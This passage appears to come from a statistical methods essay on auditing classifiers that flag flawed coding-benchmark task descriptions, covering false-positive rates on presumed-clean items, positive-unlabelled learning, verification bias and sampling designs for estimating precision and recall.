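| 2% | 55% | 20% | 8% |
| 5% | 76% | 39% | 17% |
| 15% | 91% | 68% | 41% |
| 40% | 98% | 89% | 73% |

### When the clean items are only presumed clean

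These calculations treat every flag on a clean item as a false alarm, which isn't justified when items are only presumed clean, because some may be flawed. *TestJack* found under-specified prompts in all three benchmarks where it used its less demanding method of checking, including one whose creators had reviewed the prompts.

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive what the flag rate on such a set measures. A share p of the items is flawed, and the classifier flags a share r of those. The remaining share, 1 − p, is sound, and the classifier flags a share f of that. The observed flag rate is therefore

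q = pr + (1 − p)f.

There are three unknowns and one observation. SpecValidator flagged 33 of 197 MBPP originals, so q = 16.8%. Without any review of the flags, all of these combinations fit:

| Prevalence | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | – | 16.8% | 0% |
| 10% | 80% | 9.7% | 48% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.9% | 96% |
| 30% | 40% | 6.8% | 72% |
| 50% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 50% |

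The third row describes an excellent classifier, and the last row describes random flagging. A perfect classifier would flag exactly the flawed items, so the best possible rate on this set is the prevalence of flaws, which is unknown and may not be zero.

Rearranging the equation gives q − f = p(r − f). If recall on natural flaws is higher than the false-positive rate, the observed rate overstates f and can serve as an upper limit on it. This is usually true of a classifier that works at all, but it can fail if training has taught the classifier to pass natural flaws. For example, if 20% of items are flawed, and a classifier flags 5% of the flawed items and 10% of the sound ones, the observed rate is 9%, slightly below the true false-positive rate of 10%.

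Mislabelled items matter much less when defects are very rare. He et al. cite an estimate of about one bug per 2,000 correct programs. At that rate, about 31 of their 61,539 supposedly sound functions would have an unnoticed bug. Even if the variable-misuse detector had flagged all 31, its false-positive rate would still be 5.4%. Unnoticed flaws are probably far more common in benchmark descriptions, so they can account for a large part of the flags on those descriptions.

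Human review of the flags removes some of the uncertainty. Reviewers confirmed 24 of SpecValidator's 33 MBPP flags, leaving nine false alarms if their judgements are right. Recall and the false-positive rate still depend on how many of the 197 descriptions are flawed in total:

| Truly flawed, of 197 | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 24 | 100% | 5.2% |
| 40 | 60% | 5.7% |
| 60 | 40% | 6.6% |
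| 98 | 24% | 9.1% |
| 150 | 16% | 19.1% |

The false-positive rate stays between 5% and 10% unless more than half of the descriptions are flawed, so the review gives a fairly good estimate of it, well below the raw 16.8%. Recall falls from 100% to 24% over the same range. In the last row, 76% of all descriptions are flawed but only 73% of the flagged ones are, so the classifier does worse than random flagging. Precision is 73% in every row, but its 95% interval is wide, from 56% to 85%, because there are only 33 flags.

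Jain and colleagues also solve the equation for f:

f = (q − pr) / (1 − p).

Jain and colleagues assume that the labelled positive examples, here the injected flaws, are a random sample of the real ones. If they are not, inserting the recall measured on injected flaws and an estimate of prevalence into the formula could give the wrong false-positive rate. Suppose 20% of the MBPP originals were flawed. With a recall of 80%, which is plausible for injected flaws, the formula would give a false-positive rate of 0.9%. If recall on natural flaws were 40%, the rate would be 10.9%.

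A second version of their method allows for positive examples that are mislabelled, such as altered descriptions that still determine the answer. Let b be the share of altered items that are truly flawed and a the share that the classifier flags. Then a = br + (1 − b)f, and solving this together with the equation for q gives

r = [(1 − p)a − (1 − b)q] / (b − p) and f = (bq − pa) / (b − p).

Suppose 85% of altered items and 15% of originals are flawed, and a classifier flags 70% of the altered items and 18% of the originals. Correcting for the mislabeled items in both groups raises recall to 81% and lowers the false-positive rate to 6.9%. The correction is valid only if the classifier flags injected and natural flaws at the same rate, and flags sound items at the same rate in both groups.

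### Whether a flag is an error or a discovery

The SpecValidator study interprets the same 83 flags in two ways. In one table, Akli and colleagues count them as false positives and report a rate of 18.2%. In the text, they present the flags as evidence that SpecValidator finds real defects, and they call the imperfect originals "a finding rather than an error". For HumanEval, they go back to treating such flags as false positives and attribute the "absence of false positives" to that benchmark's explicit descriptions.

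A flag on clean data can reasonably be counted as an error or as the discovery of a real flaw. Counting every flag as an error would penalise SpecValidator for the 24 flaws that reviewers confirmed, while counting every flag as a discovery would reward a classifier for flagging at random. The problem arises when researchers choose between these readings after seeing the result. They can then interpret a rate of 0% as showing that the classifier raises no false alarms, and a rate of 20% as showing that it has uncovered hidden flaws. If both outcomes count as success, neither is evidence that the classifier works.

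Researchers can avoid this by deciding, before they run the classifier, what counts as a flaw, who will review the items, and what results would count as failure. For example, they could require that reviewers who don't know which items were flagged find flaws in at least 60% of the flagged items and at most 20% of the others. SpecValidator's MBPP result would meet the first requirement, but nobody knows whether it would meet the second.

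Reviewing only the flagged items creates a further bias, which the FDA discusses as discrepant resolution. It occurs when researchers compare a new test with an imperfect standard, recheck only the cases where the two disagree, and correct the standard. Agreement between the test and the standard can only go up, because nobody rechecks the cases where they agree.

The original MBPP labels mark all 197 descriptions as clean, and SpecValidator passed 164 of them, an agreement rate of 83.2%. Reviewers confirmed flaws in 24 of the 33 descriptions it flagged, and relabeling those 24 would raise agreement to 188 of 197, or 95.4%. But if the reviewers had tossed a coin for each flag, they would have relabeled about half of the 33, and agreement would still have risen to roughly 92%. Akli and colleagues do not report a revised score of this kind, and anyone who calculates one from their data should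 not call it accuracy. For an unbiased estimate, the FDA advises rechecking at least some of the cases where the test and the standard agree, which here means reading descriptions that SpecValidator passed.

### What mislabelled clean items do in training

Flawed originals labelled "clean" also affect what a classifier learns. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as learning from positive and unlabelled data. The positive examples have reliable labels, and the rest are a mixture of positives and negatives that training treats as negative. In SpecValidator's data, the injected flaws are the positive examples and the presumed-clean originals are the mixture.

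Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, show when the wrong labels do little harm. Let y = 1 if an item is truly flawed and s = 1 if it carries a flaw label. If only flawed items carry that label, then for a description x,

p(s = 1 | x) = p(y = 1 | x) × p(s = 1 | y = 1, x).

The left side is what the classifier learns to predict. The first factor on the right is what researchers want to know, and the second is the chance that a flawed item like x has a flaw label. Elkan and Noto assume this chance is a constant, c, for all flawed items. The classifier's score is then c times the true probability. It still ranks items correctly, but all its scores are too low, so the threshold should fall from 0.5 to 0.5c.

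They illustrate this with 500 positive and 1,000 negative artificial data points. They labelled only 20% of the positive points and treated the rest of the data as negative. They then estimated c by averaging the classifier's scores over 20 labelled points held out of training, and got 0.193, close to the true 0.2. After correction, the classifier agreed closely with one trained on the right labels wherever there were many points of both kinds.

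If the assumption held for SpecValidator, mislabelled originals would be a minor problem. The training method produced 2,189 descriptions with a constraint removed. If all of those and 15% of the 2,193 originals were flawed, there would be about 2,518 flawed descriptions. Then c would be 2,189 / 2,518, or about 0.87, and a threshold of about 0.43 would correct the scores.

The assumption is unlikely to hold, because injection reproduces some kinds of flaw and not others. Suppose the training data has 500 injected examples of a missing sort order, and 50 natural ones that are labeled clean. A description that certainly has this flaw would score about 500 / 550, or 0.91. Suppose the data also has 50 descriptions that overlook a special case, and no injected flaw resembles them. All 50 are labeled clean, so the classifier learns to score such descriptions near zero, however serious the flaw.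 Lowering the threshold to 0.43 would not catch them, and lowering it much further would flag many sound descriptions.

This training error can lower the measured false-positive rate on presumed-clean items. A classifier that has learned to pass overlooked flaws will also pass them in the test set, where each pass counts as a correct decision. A fall in the flag rate after more training could therefore mean fewer false alarms or more missed flaws.

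Injected data can't be used to estimate the prevalence of natural flaws either. Elkan and Noto note that when researchers collect positive examples separately from unlabelled ones, the data do not determine how common positives are. This always applies to injection, because researchers decide how many flaws to inject.

Later methods replace the assumption of a constant c with other assumptions. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, show that a classifier can learn even when the labelled positives look nothing like the positives it will be used on. Their methods need unlabelled data from both the training setting and the new one, and negative examples must look the same in both. For specification flaws, sound descriptions in the training benchmarks would have to resemble sound ones in the new benchmark. This is more plausible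 for two batches of problems by the same writers than for MBPP's one-line requests and LiveCodeBench's long statements. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) notes that other approaches to biased positives must estimate each example's chance of having a label or make overly restrictive assumptions. None of these methods seems to have been applied to specification flaws.

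### Why the rate changes between benchmarks and thresholds

SpecValidator flagged none of the 40 HumanEval originals, 16.8% of the MBPP ones and 22.8% of the LiveCodeBench ones. If its true flag rate on HumanEval were also 16.8%, the chance of no flags in 40 items would be 0.832⁴⁰, or less than 0.1%, so the difference between HumanEval and MBPP is probably real. The difference between MBPP and LiveCodeBench could be due to chance.

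The mixture equation is consistent with several explanations for the differences. MBPP may have more natural flaws than HumanEval, or SpecValidator may raise more false alarms on short informal text. On LiveCodeBench, the training data may also be a cause. If some altered descriptions were still sound but were labeled as flawed, SpecValidator could have learned from them to flag sound problems.

The overall false-positive rate of 18.2% depends on how many items each benchmark contributed, and would have been 13.2% with equal numbers from all three. Neither figure predicts the rate on a fourth benchmark. For the same reason, the FDA recommends reporting results separately for each relevant subgroup.

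It also warns of spectrum bias, which occurs when a study leaves out the cases that are hardest to classify. A set of verified sound descriptions can have this bias if researchers keep only the items that every reviewer agreed were sound. The real benchmark also has sound descriptions that look doubtful at first, and a classifier will probably raise more false alarms on those.

A classifier's false-positive rate on the same items changes with its threshold. Raising the threshold can lower recall and the false-positive rate but never raise them, so researchers can get almost any false-positive rate by adjusting it. If one classifier has a false-positive rate of 5% with 40% recall and another has 10% with 65%, these figures don't show which is better. To compare them fairly, researchers can raise the second classifier's threshold until its false-positive rate is also 5%, then compare recall.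 They should choose the threshold on different items from those they use to report the rate, because otherwise they can fit it to chance features of one sample.

The threshold is easy to overlook when there are four labels. Suppose a classifier scores a description 0.40 for clean, 0.30 for under-specified, 0.20 for vague and 0.10 for noisy. If the label with the highest score is chosen, the description is labelled "clean", although the three defect scores add up to a 60% chance of some defect. Flagging every description whose defect scores total more than 0.5 would include this one, without any retraining.

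### The evidence that each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The classifier raises few false alarms on this benchmark. | Its flag rate on verified sound items from the benchmark, with an interval and the threshold used |
| Its false-positive rate is below 1%. | About 300 independent, verified sound items with no flags, or a larger set with a few |
| Most of its flags are correct. | Human review of a random sample of its flags on the benchmark |
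| It finds most natural flaws. | Human review of items it passed as well as items it flagged |
| Its flags on presumed-clean items are discoveries. | Review under a definition of a flaw and a standard for failure that researchers fixed beforehand |
| It will do as well on another benchmark. | Verified flawed and sound items from that benchmark |

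## Auditing flagged and unflagged items to estimate precision and recall

The most direct test of whether a classifier finds natural flaws is to run it on an unfamiliar benchmark and have people check some of the items it flagged and some it passed. The flagged items are enough to estimate precision, but estimating recall requires both groups.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the classifier and its threshold, and write down what counts as a flaw and what results would count as success.
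2. Run the classifier on a benchmark that played no part in its training or in the choice of threshold. For SpecValidator, this rules out HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench.
3. Draw one random sample from the flagged items and another from the unflagged ones.
4. Have reviewers label both samples blind, under the annotation protocol described earlier.
5. Scale each sample's result up to the size of its group, then add the groups.

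Suppose a classifier flags 180 of 1,000 items, and reviewers audit 90 flagged items and 100 unflagged ones:

| Group | Items | Audited | Flawed in the sample | Estimated flawed in the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 180 | 90 | 60 | 120 |
| Unflagged | 820 | 100 | 6 | 49 |

The classifier has caught about 120 flaws and missed about 49. The other estimates follow:

- precision = 60 / 90 = 67%
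- recall = 120 / (120 + 49) = 71%
- prevalence = (120 + 49) / 1,000 = 17%
- false-positive rate = 60 / (1,000 − 169) = 7%.

The scaling in step 5 matters because the reviewers read half of the flagged items but only about an eighth of the unflagged ones. Without it, recall would appear to be 60 / 66, or 91%, and the false-positive rate 30 / 124, or 24%.

### How precise the recall estimate is

The estimate of 49 missed flaws rests on six items. The 95% Wilson interval for 6 of 100 runs from 2.8% to 12.5%, or from 23 to 102 missed flaws among the 820 unflagged items. If the classifier caught exactly 120 flaws, its recall could be anywhere from 54% to 84%. A larger unflagged sample narrows this range, assuming that 6% of the items are still flawed:

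| Unflagged items audited | Flawed | Interval for the flawed share | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 6 | 2.8% to 12.5% | 54% to 84% |
| 200 | 12 | 3.5% to 10.2% | 59% to 81% |
| 400 | 24 | 4.1% to 8.8% | 63% to 78% |

Four times as many labels roughly halve the width of the interval. (The last row is slightly pessimistic, because 400 items are nearly half of the group.)

The number of flaws caught is also an estimate, but it adds little uncertainty. Let a be the flawed share of the n₁ audited flagged items, and b the flawed share of the n₀ audited unflagged ones. The odds of recall are the number of flaws caught divided by the number missed, and the variance of their logarithm is approximately

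(1 − a) / (n₁a) + (1 − b) / (n₀b) = 0.006 + 0.157.

The unflagged sample therefore contributes about 97% of the variance. With both sources included, the interval for recall is 53% to 84%.

This affects how to divide a fixed number of labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for evaluations with few human labels, gives two rules: divide labels in proportion to the size of each group, or use Neyman allocation, which gives more labels to the groups where they reduce the total variance most. In the example, a proportional split of the 190 labels would be 34 flagged and 156 unflagged, which is close to the best split for estimating recall. Auditing more flagged items than that mainly improves the precision estimate.

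Simple error bars for recall are unreliable, especially when the unflagged sample contains few flaws. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) found that intervals from the usual normal approximation often contain the true recall less often than their stated confidence level. Webber recommends a Bayesian simulation that repeatedly draws plausible numbers of relevant items for the flagged and unflagged groups and calculates recall from each pair.

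Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for the ones they must hand over to the other side. The law firm Sidley describes a court-ordered check called elusion testing, in which lawyers read a random sample of the documents their search left out. The sample is typically 1,000 to 2,400 documents. Most benchmarks have fewer items than that, so auditing every unflagged item may be feasible.

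A low share of flaws among unflagged items does not guarantee high recall. If 1% of the 820 unflagged items were flawed, the classifier would have missed about eight flaws. Its recall would be about 94% if it caught 120 flaws, but only about 50% if it caught eight.

### Verification bias

Auditing only flagged items causes what medical researchers call verification bias. Doctors usually give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, to patients with a positive screening result, so nobody learns how many patients with a negative result are ill. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that if the decision to verify depends only on the screening result, precision stays unbiased but recall and the false-positive rate become biased.

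The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, scales up each group as in step 5 above. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with 500 imaginary patients. Of the 100 with a positive scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those are ill. Of the 400 with a negative scan, 40 have a biopsy and five of those are ill. Recall is 91% among the patients who had a biopsy, but 57% after the correction.

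The correction cannot make up for a small sample of negatives. The corrected recall would be 77% if two of the 40 patients were ill instead of five, 87% if one were, and 100% if none were. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test with a corrected recall of 100%. A single missed case would have cut that to 70%.

The correction also assumes that the verified patients in each group resemble the unverified ones. This is doubtful in medicine, where a patient with a negative scan may have a biopsy because of symptoms. A benchmark audit would have the same problem if reviewers chose unflagged items that looked suspicious or that solvers had failed. They would probably find more flaws than in a random sample, and so underestimate recall. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) passes on the recommendation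 that a randomly chosen share of people with negative results should also have the definitive test. Benchmark researchers can follow this advice more easily than doctors, because reading a task description does not risk harming anyone.

Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 diagnostic studies from 1976 to 1980, and 26% of them had this bias without their authors recognising it.

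Auditing only flagged items can miss many defects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automated quality check flagged none of 100 conversations, but reviewers who read all 100 confirmed 23 distinct defects. An audit of flagged conversations alone would have found none of them. The language model behind the check had described many defects of this kind in its written notes, but only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules could trigger a flag.

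### What the SpecValidator audit can support

Reviewers confirmed flaws in 24 of the 33 MBPP descriptions that SpecValidator flagged, a precision of 73%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 85%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes by the reviewers, who saw only flagged descriptions and may have expected to find flaws.

The interval applies only to MBPP. If the 50 unreviewed LiveCodeBench flags are included, precision could range from 29% (24 / 83), if all 50 are false alarms, to 89% (74 / 83), if all 50 mark flawed items.

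Estimating recall on MBPP would take little extra work, because SpecValidator passed only 164 of the MBPP descriptions and most are a sentence long. If reviewers read a random 60 of these and found six flawed, SpecValidator would have missed about 16 flaws in total, and its recall would be about 59%. If they found 30 flawed, it would have missed about 82, and its recall would be about 23%. If they found none, the one-sided 95% upper limit would be eight missed flaws, which would put recall at 75% or more. These estimates would still be for a benchmark that SpecValidator was trained on.

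The newer benchmark audits have the same gap. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers called 249 of the 286 flagged tasks broken. If 10% of the 445 unflagged tasks were also broken, the filter's recall would be 85% and the broken share of the benchmark would be 40%, well above OpenAI's estimate of about 30%. Wang and colleagues had people check their auditing agent's findings but did not report a random check of the tasks it passed. Some of those tasks probably have serious flaws. Of the major issues the agent identified when it could also read solvers' attempts, Wang and colleagues had flagged only 53% as major without the attempts, on average across benchmarks.

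### Why recall on injected flaws cannot fill the gap

It is tempting to avoid auditing unflagged items by using the recall measured on injected flaws. Software engineers tried a version of this idea more than 50 years ago. A survey of software testing by the US National Bureau of Standards describes fault seeding, a method that Mills proposed in 1972. Engineers plant S faults in a program and test it. If the tests find K of the planted faults and I original ones, the estimated number of original faults is

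E = I × S / K.

The formula divides the number of original faults found by K / S, the recall on planted faults. It is correct only if original faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

In the example, the classifier caught about 120 natural flaws. If its recall is 80% on both injected and natural flaws, there are about 120 / 0.8 = 150 natural flaws, and it missed 30. If its recall on natural flaws is only 40%, there are about 120 / 0.4 = 300, and it missed 180. The number of confirmed flaws is 120 in both cases, so only an audit of unflagged items can show which case applies.

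Mills also derived a confidence level for the case in which testing finds every planted fault. If S faults were planted and the tests have found no more than E original faults, the confidence that the program has no more than E original faults is S / (S + E + 1). If a test finds all 99 planted faults and no others, the confidence that the program has no original faults is 99 / 100. A classifier that had learned only to recognise GPT-5-mini's style could find all 99 injected flaws in a benchmark and flag none of the originals, and the formula would then give 99% confidence that the originals were sound.

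*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the method's assumption that planted faults are roughly as hard to find as original ones. The researchers made 408 versions of 17 Pascal programs, planting one fault in each version, and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Both planted and original faults ranged from easy to hard to find, which the researchers took as support for the assumption. But faults of the same type varied in difficulty, and a planted fault sometimes corrected an original one.

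This is weak support for using the method on specification flaws. Two sets of faults can both range from easy to hard and still differ in average difficulty. The time before a program fails also depends on how often its inputs trigger the fault, whereas a classifier has to recognise a flaw from the text. Even in programs, injected faults can be unrepresentative. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) tested eight fuzzers, tools that run a program on many generated inputs to make it fail, and found that injected bugs tend to lie on a program's main path, which skews the results.

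### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

The Rogan-Gladen estimator goes one step further and needs no confirmed natural flaws at all. It solves the mixture equation from the previous section for prevalence p, given the flag rate q, recall r and the false-positive rate f:

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

With the audited values from the example, this gives (0.18 − 0.072) / (0.709 − 0.072) = 17%, the same as the audit. The match adds no information, because r and f came from that audit. The estimator would be useful for a new batch of items from the same source if the classifier's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

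The result changes a great deal if r and f come from injected flaws and presumed-clean items instead. For a flag rate of 18%, the estimated prevalence is:

| Recall | f = 2% | f = 7.2% | f = 15% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 21% | 15% | 5% |
| 40% | 42% | 33% | 12% |

Halving recall again roughly doubles the estimate. An error in the false-positive rate, f, can distort it even more. If f is higher than the flag rate, the estimate is negative, as it would be for SpecValidator on HumanEval with any f above zero.

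*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. Another study had found that the test had a recall of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. Correcting for these error rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. Estimating a classifier's specificity from a small set of descriptions verified as sound would cause the same problem.

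The estimator also becomes less stable as r and f get closer. At a prevalence of 15%, a 3-point error in f changes the estimate by about 3 or 4 points if r − f is 0.73, but by about 25 points if it is 0.1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that r − f can vary widely for the same judge on the same subject. When Mistral Large judged whether answers to biology questions were correct, r − f was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one comparison of two models, using one model's error rates for both ranked the worse model first with high confidence. Injected and natural flaws also come from different authors, so there is little reason to expect a classifier's error rates on injected flaws to hold for natural ones.

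### Sampling by score

Researchers can sample more heavily from unflagged items that scored just below the threshold, since these are probably more likely to be flawed than other unflagged items. To keep the estimate unbiased, they weight each sampled item by one divided by its chance of selection.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use this method at Pinterest to estimate how many views go to posts that break the rules. They use a model's risk score to help choose which posts to sample, but never as a label. They keep every post's chance of selection above zero, because weighting can't correct for a group that was never sampled. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines this weighting with separate score bands, and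 proves that under certain conditions the combination has a lower error than either technique alone.

Sampling by score band may help only modestly with specification flaws. Suppose 160 of the 820 unflagged items scored just below the threshold and 20% of them are flawed, compared with 2.6% of the other 660. Auditing 50 from each band gives a standard error of about 17 missed flaws, compared with 19 for a simple random sample of 100. The gain would be smaller still if the classifier gave most of its missed flaws very low scores, which is likely for descriptions that read as complete. Heavy weights also make the estimate fragile, because if reviewers audit only one in 50 of the low-scoring items, each flaw they find there counts as 50.

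### Reviewer errors and related items

Reviewers who wrongly call a few sound items flawed can distort the recall estimate more than reviewers who miss some flaws. Suppose reviewers find every flaw but also call 3% of sound items flawed. About half of the six apparent flaws in the example's unflagged sample would then be mistakes, and true recall would be 82% instead of the estimated 71%. If reviewers instead missed 20% of the flaws in both groups, the 71% estimate would still be correct, because the counts of flaws the classifier caught and missed would both be too low by the same proportion.

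However, reviewers may miss a larger share of the flaws among unflagged items, because a missing requirement that the classifier missed may also be hard for a person to notice. If reviewers caught 90% of the flaws among flagged items but only 60% among unflagged ones, the true recall would be 62%. Having a second reviewer check every item helps with both kinds of error. Rechecking only the six apparent flaws could only lower the count of flaws the classifier missed, which would bias the recall estimate upward.

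The intervals above are too narrow if many of the items come from the same author or software project. If each project contributes m of the n audited items and the correlation between items in a project is ρ, the sample is equivalent to about n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent items. With five items from each of 20 projects and a correlation of 0.2, the 100 audited items are equivalent to about 56 independent ones.

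A cluster bootstrap allows for this by resampling whole projects. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, applied it to 82 papers. The researchers drew 82 papers with replacement 10,000 times, each time recalculating the prevalence from all of the drawn papers' comparisons. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. This method is also unreliable with only a handful of projects, and auditing more projects helps more than auditing extra items from the same ones.

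### Comparisons at equal review cost

A precision of 67% is useful only if simpler methods do worse. If reviewers picked 180 of the 1,000 items at random, they would find about 30 flaws, compared with 120 in the 180 that the classifier flagged. The classifier therefore helps them find about four times as many flaws in the same amount of time.

Comparing the classifier with a current language model given a careful prompt is a harder test. The language model should rank the items from the same descriptions, and reviewers should audit its top 180.

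Reviewers can compare the two lists by reading only the items that appear on one but not the other. Suppose the classifier and the prompted model flag 110 items in common, and each flags another 70 that the other passes. The shared items add the same number of flaws to both totals, so the difference depends only on the other 140. If 28 of the classifier's 70 are flawed and 42 of the prompted model's 70 are, the prompted model finds 14 more flaws for the same review time. If the prompted model costs more to run, researchers can convert the extra cost into review hours and shorten its list by the number of items reviewers could read in that time.

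Estimating either method's recall still requires a sample of the items that both methods passed. The prostate cancer study that Day and colleagues analysed lacked such a sample. Its 403 participants each had three screening tests, and those with any positive result were offered a biopsy. Of the participants who were negative on all three, 220 had no biopsy and only one did. The results could be used to compare how many cancers the tests found, but not to estimate how many all three missed.

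### Separate results for each kind of flaw

A single recall figure can hide a complete failure on one kind of flaw. Zhang and colleagues found that the ordering agent's judge was better at detecting faults within one reply, such as an invented statistic, than faults that depended on earlier turns, such as an item the customer had never ordered. For benchmark descriptions, the annotation protocol already separates flaws visible in the text from those that appear only when the text is compared with the tests.

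Suppose 52 of the 60 flaws in the flagged sample and two of the six in the unflagged sample are visible in the text. After scaling, recall is 86% for visible flaws and 33% for the others. The 33% estimate is based on four missed flaws in the sample, and its interval runs from about 17% to 55%. An audit large enough to estimate overall recall may therefore be too small to estimate recall for each kind of flaw, so researchers should choose the most important kinds beforehand and set the sample size for those.

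### Criteria for success and failure

The right standard depends on what happens to a flagged item. If a person reviews it, a false alarm costs some reading time. If a program deletes it, a false alarm removes a sound task from the benchmark, and the loss may change what the benchmark measures if false alarms are more common among long or difficult tasks. The thresholds below are examples that researchers can adapt before an audit:

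| Result | Ranking items for human review | Removing items automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The lower limit for precision is at least twice the prevalence, and the classifier finds at least as many flaws as a prompted current model at equal cost. | The lower limit for precision is at least 90%, and the upper limit for the false-positive rate is at most 2%. |
| Fail | The upper limit for precision is below twice the prevalence, or the prompted model clearly finds more flaws. | The upper limit for precision is below 90%, or the lower limit for the false-positive rate is above 2%. |
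| Undecided | Anything else | Anything else |

The classifier in the example has a precision of 67%, with an interval of 56% to 76%. It meets the first condition for ranking because even the lower limit is more than three times the estimated prevalence of 17%. It fails as an automatic filter because it would delete about 60 sound items along with 120 flawed ones.

SpecValidator's MBPP result would also fail the standard for automatic removal, since the upper limit on its precision is 85%. We can't yet tell whether it is useful for ranking, because nobody knows how common flaws are among the descriptions it passed.

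Neither use necessarily requires high recall. A classifier that finds a third of the flawed items still saves reviewers time, and deleting those items still improves a benchmark. Researchers need high recall when they want to treat the unflagged items as sound. They should then also set an upper limit, such as 5%, on the flawed share of those items. The example would not meet a 5% limit, because the interval for that share runs from 2.8% to 12.5%.

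These criteria also determine the smallest useful audit. To show with 95% confidence that precision is at least 90%, reviewers must confirm all of 29 flagged items, or 45 of 46. Researchers should specify in the plan how many more items they will audit if the result is undecided, because otherwise they could keep adding items until the classifier passes by luck. If it fails and they change its threshold or retrain it, they need fresh items for the next audit, because the labels from the first have already influenced the classifier.
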